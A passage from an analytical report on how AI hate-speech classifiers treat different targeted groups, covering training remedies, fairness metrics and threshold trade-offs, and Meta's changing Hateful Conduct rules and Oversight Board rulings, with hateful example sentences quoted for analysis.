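| People with cognitive disabilities | 59.8 | 17.6 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
| People with physical disabilities | 57.8 | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Gay people | 54.9 | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Asian people | 53.3 | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Training on all groups narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 29.5 to 20.8 points. Every group improved, and the lowest score rose from 9.8 to 67.1, so the gap didn't narrow at the expense of the best groups. But the untrained model could hardly do the task, and a model that starts near zero will improve on almost any group with almost any relevant data.

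The extra data also probably did not help weak groups in particular. The 12 groups averaged 28.1 before training, slightly above the model's 24.6 on the whole test set. Afterwards they averaged 79.9, below the overall 83.4. Part of the remaining gap between groups arises because some have a larger share of hateful texts than others. But at that overall score, if error rates were equal across groups, these unequal shares would produce a gap of at most about 14 points. The rest must come from real differences between groups or from chance.

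Training on one group's texts alone widened the gap to 35.6 points and left the scores for seven groups below what flagging every text would achieve. The researchers conclude that a model needs examples about many groups, but the version trained on all groups also had more than 30 times as much data. Their tests with DeBERTa-v3, a small model that doesn't generate text, allow a fairer comparison. Training it on 2,000 texts about 34 groups instead of 2,000 about one group raised its average F1 on four test sets from 70.8 to 72.6. They also attribute a much larger gain of 10.2 points to covering more groups, but that comparison is between 2,000 texts and 10,000. Covering more groups helps, but the amount of data probably explains most of the difference.

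### Results on other test sets

The researchers didn't retrain Llama Guard itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Meta had built it on, and compared the two.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBench (machine-written) | 78.3 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| HateXplain | 69.3 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Davidson (tweets) | 74.4 | 82.6 | 76.0 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 60.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 |

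The gains held on all three sets of human-written posts. But four older detectors that had already been trained on hate speech data gained an average of 8.3 points on HateBench and less than half a point on the human-written sets. One of them, trained on Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, gained 8.4 points on HateBench and lost 3.2 on HateXplain. Much of what these detectors learned therefore seems specific to machine-written text. *PersonaHate* does not report scores by group for the retrained Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unknown whether that model misses fewer attacks on straight people and men than Llama Guard does.

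Topic-specific training data did help the weakest cases in another experiment. The researchers generated 540 training texts about six newer topics, such as hostility over masks and vaccines, and tested three models on existing posts about those topics. For the detector trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data, the gap between the best and worst topic fell from 35.0 to 22.3 points, as the worst score rose by 14.4 points and the best by 1.7. Only some of these topics correspond to a social group, however.

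Generated text may not be necessary. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli expanded 1,000 human-written posts to about 31,000 in several ways. With the original posts alone, a DeBERTa classifier's F1 for hateful posts ranged from 0.49 for religion to 0.76 for sexuality. Repeating the posts raised the F1 for religion to 0.57. Adding altered copies, with words replaced by synonyms or randomly inserted, deleted and swapped, raised it to 0.60. Adding texts from Llama 3.1 8B, with the target group named in the prompt, raised it to 0.59. The altered copies improved all seven categories and narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 27 to 22 points. Developers should therefore try the simpler methods first, and judge generated text by how much it improves on them.

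### Twelve datasets and nine kinds of target

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (2025). They combined 12 English datasets into a set of 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased, and had models identify which of nine characteristics, such as gender, race, nationality or age, each text attacked or stereotyped. Their main measure of inequality is the difference between the highest and lowest miss rates across the nine characteristics.

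For Llama Guard 3 without examples in the prompt, that difference was 51 percentage points. Since a miss rate can't be below zero, the model missed at least 51% of the texts about its worst category. The kind of text may explain some of this gap, because the benchmark includes many sentences that merely link men or women to particular occupations. Even with ten examples in the prompt, Llama Guard's F1 was zero on one set of these sentences and below 1% on another, compared with 90% on HateXplain. Meta designed the model to detect hate, and the benchmark counts these sentences under gender, so the gap is weak evidence of how the model treats openly hateful texts about each group.

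### Reweighting

Majumdar and colleagues also trained six smaller models, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on part of the benchmark. They trained each model once normally and once with reweighting, which increases the penalty for missing an attack on a characteristic with few examples. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Miss-rate gap (points) | Overall miss rate | False positive rate |
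|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 49.0 → 18.5 | 8.2% → 5.0% | 29.9% → 32.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 30.7 → 19.2 | 9.7% → 3.3% | 22.1% → 32.5% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 31.2 → 20.8 | 7.5% → 4.7% | 20.3% → 22.5% |
| GPT-2-large | 48.3 → 27.1 | 11.0% → 2.9% | 29.5% → 55.0% |

The gap narrowed for all six models, and RoBERTa-base must also have improved on its worst category. Before reweighting, it missed at least 49% of the texts in that category. Afterwards, its F1 over all nine characteristics was 0.89, so it must have missed fewer than 20% of all targets. With that overall miss rate and a gap of 18.5 points, the miss rate in the worst category must have been below 49%.

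After reweighting, every model also raised more false alarms. The increase was small for DeBERTa-v2-XL, but GPT-2-large ended up flagging more than half of the unbiased texts. Majumdar and colleagues also trained the reweighted models for six passes through the data instead of four, so the weights may not explain the whole change. The training and test texts came from the same 12 datasets, so the study does not show that the gains would hold on other data.

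In other cases, a gap narrows partly because results get worse for the better-treated group. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, trained a classifier to ignore whether a tweet was in African-American English, so they compared groups of writers rather than groups targeted by speech. With one method, wrong "abusive" labels fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for African-American English but rose from 4.9% to 5.9% for other tweets. About a third of the narrowing came from that rise. The method worked only after they also gave both dialects the same mix of abusive and harmless tweets in the training data.

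### Better prompts, and texts aimed at two groups

Majumdar and colleagues gave prompted models the labelled examples most similar to each text. They also measured the gap between the miss rate for texts aimed at two groups at once, such as a claim that Asian mothers brainwash their children, and the rates for texts aimed at only one of the two. The table gives all gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Gap between single targets | Gap for gender plus sexual orientation | Gap for gender plus race | False positive rate |
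|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no examples | 51.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, ten examples | 75.6 | 79.5 | 71.8 | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 43.3 | 73.6 | 26.2 | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 27.4 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, reweighted | 19.2 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, reweighted | 20.8 | 27.8 | 30.5 | 22.5% |

With examples, Llama Guard's overall miss rate fell from 44% to 36%, but the gap between individual targets grew by almost 25 points. It most likely improved on the targets it already detected well, though the study doesn't give the miss rates for each target needed to confirm this. Examples narrowed the gap for the general-purpose models, but these models also flagged more than half of the unbiased texts, which tends to make miss rates more equal. Llama Guard's F1 also depended on the choice of examples, falling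 from 69% to 66% with ten random ones and rising to 75% with ten similar ones.

The reweighted models did well on texts with one target but much worse on texts with two. Only about 12% of the biased texts had more than one target, so the models had fewer combinations to learn from. Majumdar and colleagues don't say whether naming only one of two targets counts as a miss. If it does, some of these texts would still reach a moderator, but a researcher tallying attacks on each group would count too few. Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples had smaller gaps but many more false alarms. None of the remedies combined small gaps for both kinds of text with few false alarms.

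### What a test on dehumanizing speech would need

A model could get better at detecting hate speech in general without getting better at detecting dehumanizing speech. To show that training improves detection of dehumanizing speech, researchers would have to test the model on human-written posts from a source not used in training, with labels that separate dehumanizing speech from other hate speech and from harmless posts about the same groups. They would also have to publish the recall and false positive rate for each group before and after training.

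The existing test sets are too small for this. HateBench averages 107 hateful texts per group. If 6% were dehumanizing, as in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, each group would have six or seven on average, far fewer than the 200 or so needed to detect a moderate difference in recall. *PersonaHate*'s method could supply the training texts, but its judges labeled texts only for whether they were hate speech. They would have to label the texts again for dehumanization, and people would have to check those labels separately for each group.

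## Which errors a platform makes, and for whom

A platform that knew its classifier's exact error rates for every group would still have to decide which errors to accept. In a hypothetical example, a platform hosts 100,000 posts about group A and 100,000 about group B, and 1% of the posts about each group are dehumanizing. The classifier has a recall of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.02 for A, and a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.005 for B. The platform removes every post the classifier flags.

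| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing posts removed | 920 | 800 |
| Dehumanizing posts left up | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,980 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| F1 on the platform | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| F1 if half the posts were dehumanizing | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The classifier leaves up two and a half times as many attacks on B as on A, even though its F1 score is much higher for B. It also removes four times as many harmless posts about A as about B, which harms people who write about A. F1 combines both kinds of error, so someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the classifier protects B better from attacks.

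### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision is low because harmless posts vastly outnumber dehumanizing ones. For A, 2% of 99,000 harmless posts is more than twice as many as 92% of 1,000 dehumanizing posts. With p for the positive share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the odds that a flagged post is dehumanizing are:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × r / f

For A, r / f is 46, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is dehumanizing by 46. On a balanced test set, where the odds start at 1 to 1, 98% of flags are correct. On the platform, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a flag raises them to 46 to 99, so fewer than a third of flags are correct.

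A balanced test would also rank the two groups in the wrong order for this platform. F1 is higher for group A when half the posts are dehumanizing, but higher for group B when the share is below about 9%.

Studies of hate speech in general suggest that the example's 1% is not unusually low. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that an average of 0.29% of tweets are hateful across eight languages. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a definition that also covers attacks on political groups and found an average of 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of Nigerian tweets are hateful, compared with 31% of the texts in English test sets. These are shares of all tweets, and the share is probably higher among tweets about a frequently attacked group.

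Tonneau and colleagues measured how much scores drop on real tweets. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a random sample of tweets. Part of the drop occurs because average precision falls when positive examples are rare. But real tweets also include many insults that attack no protected group, and these made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

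### Three standards of fairness

The classifier in the example treats A and B differently, but people who want equal treatment disagree about what should be equal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal recall ("equal opportunity") and the stricter "equalized odds". A third standard is equal precision ("predictive parity").

| Standard | Requirement |
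|---|---|
| Equal recall | Pr(flagged \| dehumanizing, A) = Pr(flagged \| dehumanizing, B) |
| Equalized odds | Equal recall, and Pr(flagged \| harmless, A) = Pr(flagged \| harmless, B) |
| Equal precision | Pr(dehumanizing \| flagged, A) = Pr(dehumanizing \| flagged, B) |

The classifier in the example fails all three. *Lost in Moderation* adopted equalized odds as its standard for auditing moderation services.

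Hardt and colleagues were considering decisions such as loans, where a positive verdict benefits the person being assessed. In moderation, equal recall protects the targets of attacks, and equal false positive rates protect people who write harmless posts. Equal precision lets a moderator trust a flag to the same degree whichever group the post is about.

If the same share of posts about each group were dehumanizing, a classifier could meet all three standards. With B's error rates for both groups, its precision would be 0.62 for both. Now suppose that 3% of the posts about A are dehumanizing instead of 1%. With the same error rates, the classifier removes 2,400 dehumanizing posts about A and 485 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.83 for A and still 0.62 for B. To lower A's precision to 0.62, the platform would have to remove 1,485 harmless posts about A instead of 485, or let its recall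 for A fall to 26%. Either change would make the error rates unequal, and so would raising B's precision instead.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict between equal precision and equal error rates is unavoidable for any imperfect classifier when the share of positive cases differs between groups. The paper examines COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, while its maker replied that the tool was equally precise for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so equal precision required unequal error rates.

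Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that return probabilities. Let y be the average score of a group's dehumanizing posts and x the average score of its other posts. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that a score of 10% is right about 10% of the time, they must add up to the number of dehumanizing posts:

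p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

Suppose a model's scores are calibrated for posts about each of two groups. If dehumanizing posts get the same average score for both groups, and so do other posts, then the share of posts that are dehumanizing must also be the same for both, unless the model predicts perfectly, scoring every dehumanizing post 1 and every other post 0. Kleinberg and colleagues add that coming close to meeting all these conditions requires nearly equal shares or nearly perfect prediction, and that human decision-makers face the same limits.

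More recent work looks for ways to reduce the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that approximate fairness is possible, but that the more the groups' positive shares differ, the more fairness must be given up to keep the same predictive power. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) accounts for how people respond to a classifier. A platform could punish attacks on A more heavily until they were as rare as attacks on B, and equal error rates would then produce equal precision. But the penalty for the same insult would depend on its target.

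### A separate cut-off for each group

A platform whose classifier returns scores can change the errors for one group by moving that group's cut-off. Researchers have used this method to reduce gaps between groups in hate speech detection, according to *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025). The next table applies the method to the original example, with 1% of posts about each group dehumanizing. It assumes the scores of dehumanizing and harmless posts form two bell curves of equal width.

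| Cut-offs | Attacks left up, A | Attacks left up, B | Harmless posts removed, A | Harmless posts removed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 200 | 1,980 | 495 |
| Lower for B | 80 | 80 | 1,980 | 2,190 |
| Higher for A | 200 | 200 | 440 | 495 |
| Lower for B and higher for A | 116 | 116 | 1,170 | 1,305 |

Recall is equal for A and B in each of the last three rows. Lowering the cut-off for B removes 120 more attacks and 1,695 more harmless posts, or about 14 harmless posts per attack. Raising the cut-off for A keeps up 1,540 more harmless posts but also leaves up 120 more attacks on A, and it doesn't change the results for B. Moving both cut-offs leaves up 232 attacks instead of 280 without removing more harmless posts in total, although people who write about B lose 810 more posts.

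That last option improves the overall result because the original cut-offs were inconsistent. Under the same assumptions, the platform removed a post about A once it had a 3% chance of being dehumanizing, but a post about B only at 16%. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argue for a single cut-off on the estimated probability, because it holds everyone to the same standard and prevents the most harm for a given number of interventions. They estimated from Florida court data that making false positive rates equal for black and white defendants would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7%, if judges detained the same number of people.

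A single probability cut-off doesn't protect groups equally. Suppose again that 3% of posts about A and 1% of those about B are dehumanizing, that the classifier separates dehumanizing from harmless posts equally well for both groups, and that the platform removes every post with at least a 10% chance of being dehumanizing. It would catch about 91% of the dehumanizing posts about A and 85% of those about B, and remove 1.8% of the harmless posts about A and 0.8% of those about B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that such gaps can remain even when the same share of posts about each group is dehumanizing, if one group has more posts that are very likely to be dehumanizing.

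A single cut-off can also hide a failure to detect attacks on one group. If 1% of posts about B were attacks, a classifier that gave every post about B a score of 1% would be correct on average, but the platform would never remove an attack on B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a decision-maker could similarly ignore information about one group of defendants so that they all fall below the cut-off.

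Equalized odds usually lowers performance more than equal recall does. Hardt and colleagues tested both on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. A lender with one cut-off for everyone would have made 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal recall and 80.2% under equalized odds. Profit is lowest under equalized odds because the lender must classify everyone as badly as the group that is hardest to classify. The lender may also have to decide at random for people with middling scores. On a platform, that could mean removing one of two posts about the same group with the same score and leaving the other up, which would be hard to explain to their authors.

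Separate cut-offs also require a lot of data. If 1% of posts about a group are dehumanizing, annotators would have to label about 20,000 random posts about that group to find the 200 or so dehumanizing ones needed to compare recall. For *HateDay*, annotators labelled 20,000 tweets from each of 12 languages and countries, and found between 31 and 430 hateful tweets in each sample, counting all target groups together. The platform would need a rule for posts that attack people who belong to two groups, such as Muslim women, if the groups' cut-offs differ.

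### Equal protection for every group

The basic argument for equal recall is that a rule against dehumanizing speech applies to everyone, and people can't move to a group that the classifier protects better. The identity swaps in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* support this argument, at least for hate speech in general, because changing only the group's name made some models miss an attack. A platform can reasonably be expected to correct that kind of error.

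Hardt and colleagues also argue that if a lender must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, it bears the cost of classifying one group badly and so has a reason to improve. The argument is weaker for platforms. If a platform lowers its cut-off for B and removes posts automatically, poor classification mostly hurts people who write harmless posts about B, rather than the platform.

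The main objection to requiring equal recall is that a platform could comply by catching fewer attacks on the better-protected group. In the example, it could raise the cut-off for A and leave up 400 attacks instead of 280. A useful rule would therefore also set a minimum recall for every group. Exposure can still differ when recall is equal, because if A receives three times as many attacks as B, three times as many will stay up.

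### More protection where violence is likely

Some missed attacks do more damage than others. If a missed attack is k times as bad as removing a harmless post, a platform minimizes total harm by removing posts whose chance of being dehumanizing is above 1 / (1 + k). With the original cut-offs in the example, the platform in effect treats a missed attack on A as about 32 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and a missed attack on B as about 5 times as bad. If members of A are in danger of violence and members of B are not, unequal recall could be the right policy.

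*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* cites research that links online hate to attacks on refugees in Germany and to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's contested moderation decisions, wants companies to evaluate automated moderation by how well it works for the users "most vulnerable and most at risk".

Twitter showed no sign of such priorities in 2022. About 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after posting. Violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than others, although the sample was too small to reveal a modest difference. One tweet still online called Rwanda's president a cockroach while threatening Tutsi, and another called Muslims pigs and urged readers to hunt them.

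Deciding which groups qualify is difficult. Research linking hate speech to violence doesn't provide a value for k, and past violence is an imperfect guide to where it will happen next. Groups would lobby to be included, and governments might too. A platform could avoid choosing groups by giving priority to posts that combine dehumanizing language with a call for violence, whoever the target is. Annotators agree most about extreme cases, so moderators should make fewer mistakes with them. But this approach would do little about posts that repeatedly compare a group to vermin without calling for violence, which may make later violence easier to accept.

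### Priority to speakers

In the example, the platform removes 2,475 harmless posts and 1,720 dehumanizing ones. Many people would hold the platform more responsible for removing a harmless post, which is its own act, than for missing an attack that someone else wrote.

When a platform wrongly removes posts, it often silences members of the groups it is trying to protect, because classifiers tend to flag reclaimed slurs and minority dialects (*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, 2026). People who describe their own experiences of racism run the same risk. Quartz cites a human rights review of Meta's moderation during the 2021 conflict between Israel and Palestine, which found "greater over-enforcement" of Arabic content. Removing more posts to protect Palestinians could therefore silence more Palestinians.

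Flagging fewer comments reduces false alarms but misses more toxic comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) measured this trade-off for toxicity, a broader category than dehumanizing speech, by having Anthropic's Sonnet label 60,668 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Using its own cut-off, Sonnet flagged 27.1% of them, with a recall of 0.745 and a false positive rate of 0.232. When it was limited to flagging the same share as human annotators, 7.5%, the false positive rate fell to 0.050, but recall fell to 0.382, meaning that Sonnet missed 62% of toxic comments, up from 26%.

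Critics of the speaker-first position can reply that dehumanizing posts silence people too. Someone who keeps seeing their group compared to insects may stop posting, and false positive rates don't count the posts they would have written. Platforms can make mistakes less harmful by showing a doubtful post to fewer people instead of deleting it, but its author may then never learn of the decision or be able to contest it.

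### Human review instead of equal scores

A false alarm does much less damage if a person reads the post before the platform removes it. On this view, platforms should spend less effort on equalizing a classifier's scores and more on the people who check its output. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommends that automated systems help human moderators rather than replace them, and that users be able to appeal.

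There is good evidence for dividing the work this way. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, even GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. But the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest included about half of the hateful ones, so moderators who review the highest-scoring tweets first will find many of them quickly. The study estimates that preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The moderators Twitter reported having would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across six languages, and very little in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

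However, moderators can only correct errors in the posts they see. In the example, the 200 missed attacks on B would never reach them. Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores with the targets of all hateful tweets. Attacks based on gender were overrepresented among these misses in 7 of the 12 languages and countries, and attacks based on politics in 10. Attacks based on religion were underrepresented in 10. Moderators who read only the top 1% would therefore tend to see a smaller share of the attacks on women than of those on religious groups, even if they judged each post fairly.

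Moderators can catch more hateful tweets by reading further down the list, but their workload grows quickly. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of hateful ones. Repeated exposure to such material can also harm moderators. The later study's estimates are more encouraging partly because it ranked tweets by engagement as well as by score, and counted how much exposure moderators prevented. That is a sensible way to limit harm, but attacks on a small community could end up at the bottom of the list if few people outside it see them.

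Human reviewers also make mistakes. EFF describes a Polish Facebook post from April 2023 that targeted trans people. Meta's automated systems failed to prioritize it, and when it reached human reviewers, they decided it broke no rules.

Platforms still need to compare groups when humans review posts, but different errors matter at each stage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most when a test only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates when the decision itself imposes a penalty. A platform could set its cut-offs for sending posts to reviewers so that miss rates are equal across groups, then check how often the reviewers wrongly remove posts about each group.

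In the example, lowering the cut-off for B would send reviewers 1,815 more posts, of which 120 are attacks. At a minute per post and the $20 hourly wage that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* assumes for moderators, the extra work would cost about $600, or $5 for each of the 120 attacks. If the reviewers judged correctly, the other 1,695 posts would stay up.

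## Platform rules and law: Facebook, Meta and the European Union

In 2020 Facebook decided that its automated systems should stop treating attacks on all groups alike. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) described the plan from internal documents in the Washington Post article *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. Until then, Facebook had followed practices it considered "race-blind", and its systems treated "White people are stupid" the same way as an antisemitic slur.

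### Facebook's 2020 change

Since at least 2017, Black users had complained that hate speech against them was growing while Facebook suspended their accounts for discussing discrimination. The company studied these complaints in Project Vibe, which included interviews in users' homes. Mark Luckie, a former manager who took part, told Dwoskin and colleagues that the results were so unflattering that the company didn't want them circulated. In 2019, outside civil rights auditors also found that Facebook was removing posts in which people spoke out about discrimination.

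In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Facebook employees posted an internal chart of the derogatory terms that the company's automated systems removed most often. The top three were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". The systems removed slurs against Black, Jewish and transgender people less often. The chart counts only removals, so it doesn't prove that the systems missed a larger share of those slurs. People may have typed "cracker" more often, sometimes in posts about food.

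Facebook responded with the WoW Project, named after "the worst of the worst", a category that included slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race. Engineers scored each type of attack by how much harm they thought it did, so a dehumanizing comparison could rank below an ordinary expression of contempt. For example, "Men are pigs" ranked below "Gay people are disgusting".

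In the first phase, which Facebook announced to a small group of staff in October 2020, its systems stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. This cut deletions by about 10,000 posts a day. Facebook still classed the comments as hate speech, and users could still report them. Anyone who checked the automated deletions against the written rules would therefore have found a higher miss rate for attacks on men, as the engineers intended.

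Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed an approach that "takes power and historical dynamics into account". Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued that people can't discuss racism if blunt algorithms filter out criticism of white people. The Post quoted no opponents of the change. One objection is that Facebook promised everyone protection from attacks based on race or sex, then enforced the promise less strictly for some people without saying so publicly.

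Some Black users complained that the change hadn't helped. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, avoided the word "white" because Facebook's systems often removed posts that contained it. In November 2020, Instagram removed a post asking people to thank a Black woman for saving the country.

The effect on error rates is unknown because the 10,000 posts a day must have included both real insults and harmless discussions of racism, and the documents don't give the proportions. At the time, Facebook did not publish the accuracy of its hate speech algorithms or collect data on whether it removed more posts from some groups than from others. A year later, the company said it would study whether it treated Black users differently. According to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021), the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns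 against antisemitism, said the company's progress report was not enough and asked for an independent expert review.

### Which comparisons Meta bans

Facebook had previously changed only how it enforced its rules. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, changed the rules and renamed its hate speech policy the "Hateful Conduct" policy. The policy has two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most severe attacks. It protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and gender identity, and it also protects immigrants and refugees. Tier 2 covers insults, calls for exclusion and some other attacks, but it doesn't protect people on the basis of immigration status.

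The next table compares the rules that Meta published in February 2024 with the wording of Meta's *Hateful conduct* in October 2026.

| Comparison or claim | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, "inferior" animals, bacteria | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Savages, devils, monsters | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Black people as farm equipment | Tier 1, as dehumanizing speech | Tier 1, as a harmful stereotype |
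| Women as household objects or property | Tier 1 | Not listed |
| Transgender or non-binary people as "it" | Tier 1 | Not listed |
| Excrement | Tier 1 | Not listed |
| Diseases such as cancer | Tier 1 | Not listed |
| Filth | Tier 1 | Tier 2, as an insult about dirtiness |
| Thieves and other non-violent criminals | Tier 1 | Tier 2, as an insult about character |

Meta's old rules banned three comparisons between particular groups and objects, and it still bans only the one about Black people. It now defines dehumanizing speech as comparisons with animals, pathogens and other "sub-human life forms", a definition that omits objects. In Haslam's terms, Meta kept its bans on explicit animalistic comparisons and dropped nearly all its bans on mechanistic ones.

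Meta's internal guidance supports this reading. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* quotes a guideline that lets users call a trans person "it". The Intercept (2025) obtained examples in which Meta allows users to describe immigrants as filthy and as excrement. In these examples, Meta also permits "Migrants are no better than vomit" but expects moderators to remove "Muslims make me want to throw up". The tiers show that Meta treats the two groups differently, though this pair alone does not, because the statements differ in wording as well as in target.

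### The same sentence under Meta's rules

The table shows what a plain reading of the current rules requires for four sentences when only the group named in them changes.

| Sentence | Immigrants | Muslims | Trans people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All ... are cockroaches" | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| "All ... are thieves" | Allow | Remove | Remove |
| "All ... are filthy" | Allow | Remove | Remove |
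| "All ... are mentally ill" | Allow | Remove | Allow |

Meta doesn't protect immigrants from the last three because these are Tier 2 insults. It allows the last sentence about trans people because it makes an exception for claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. "All Mexicans are thieves" breaks the rules because national origin is a protected characteristic, but "All immigrants are thieves" doesn't, even if the writer means the same people.

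Suppose a classifier applies these rules perfectly. If a researcher tests it against labels that count all four sentences as hateful, its recall will be 100% for Muslims, 75% for trans people and 25% for immigrants. Retraining it to equalize recall across the groups would make it worse at enforcing Meta's policy. Similarly, in the identity swaps described earlier, Hy4 missed more attacks on immigrants after it received a definition of hate speech that didn't mention immigration status.

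An auditor has to compare a platform's classifier with the platform's own rules before calling a gap in detection between groups an error, and judge separately whether the rules are fair. Openly dehumanizing comparisons with animals are the easiest case to judge, since Meta's rules on them are the same for every protected group and for immigrants. If a classifier catches "cockroaches" less often when the target is immigrants, Meta's rules don't justify the difference. But a classifier that doesn't flag a post describing women as household property may be applying the current rules correctly, and a model trained on older labels would wrongly flag it.

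Meta says it allows these exceptions because people use insulting language when they discuss political or religious topics such as immigration, transgender rights and homosexuality. This argument is strongest for disputed policies, such as who may use which bathroom. It is weaker for calling immigrants filthy, which a debate about immigration does not seem to require.

Some exceptions existed before they appeared in the public rules. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), Meta's internal guidance already allowed calls to exclude people from sports on the basis of gender before January 2025, although the published policy didn't mention this. An auditor who had only the public text would have counted decisions to leave such posts up as mistakes.

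### More than half of a group

Tier 1 doesn't apply to attacks on less than half of a group. According to the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), moderators remove a claim that all or most migrants are rapists but allow a claim that some are. When the proportion is unclear, they leave the post up.

One of the two posts in that decision was a German image saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left it up because it might have referred to all, most or only some migrants. A majority of the Board read it as an attack on immigrants in general and ordered its removal. They also asked Meta to reverse its presumption and treat a post as an attack on the whole group unless the writer clearly refers to a smaller part of it. A minority thought that this would unduly burden users, and that the post raised a legitimate subject before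 an election.

The choice of presumption could change a classifier's score more than retraining would. Few people who dehumanize a group write "all" or "most", and HateCheck's "... are scum" contains neither word. If Meta applied its presumption strictly to comparisons as well as to accusations of crime, its moderators would leave up many such sentences that they would remove under the Board's presumption. The public rules don't specify which presumption to use, and a language model asked to enforce the policy needs that information.

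### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In April 2025 it published its first decisions since the January changes, covering 11 cases. The Board complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not said publicly whether it had studied their effect on human rights beforehand. It asked Meta to assess the risks to immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, take steps to reduce them, and report on the results every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy because rules should use neutral terms.

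The January changes did not affect the outcome of any of these cases. In the cases about videos of transgender people, a majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the posts could stay up under both the old and new rules. A minority thought the posts broke the old rules, including one Meta deleted in January that banned denying a protected group's existence.

Meta replied in June 2025 in an update to its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024). It said that it had assessed the risks before making the changes and had considered safeguards such as its other policies and users' reports, but it did not publish the assessment there. At the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility" of both the further study and the change of wording. The policy still contained the word "transgenderism" in October 2026.

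The Board also found failures unrelated to the new rules. In one of the April cases, Meta's systems had failed to detect a comment about people with Down syndrome that the Board called a blatant example of dehumanizing speech. In another decision, the Board overturned Meta's choice to leave up two posts that used emojis to target Black people. According to Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*, the company accepted a recommendation to audit the training data of its automated systems for such uses of emojis. These cases show that Meta misses dehumanizing speech that its own rules forbid, but a few appeals can't show how often, or whether it misses more of the speech against some groups than others.

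### Language models take over the reviewing

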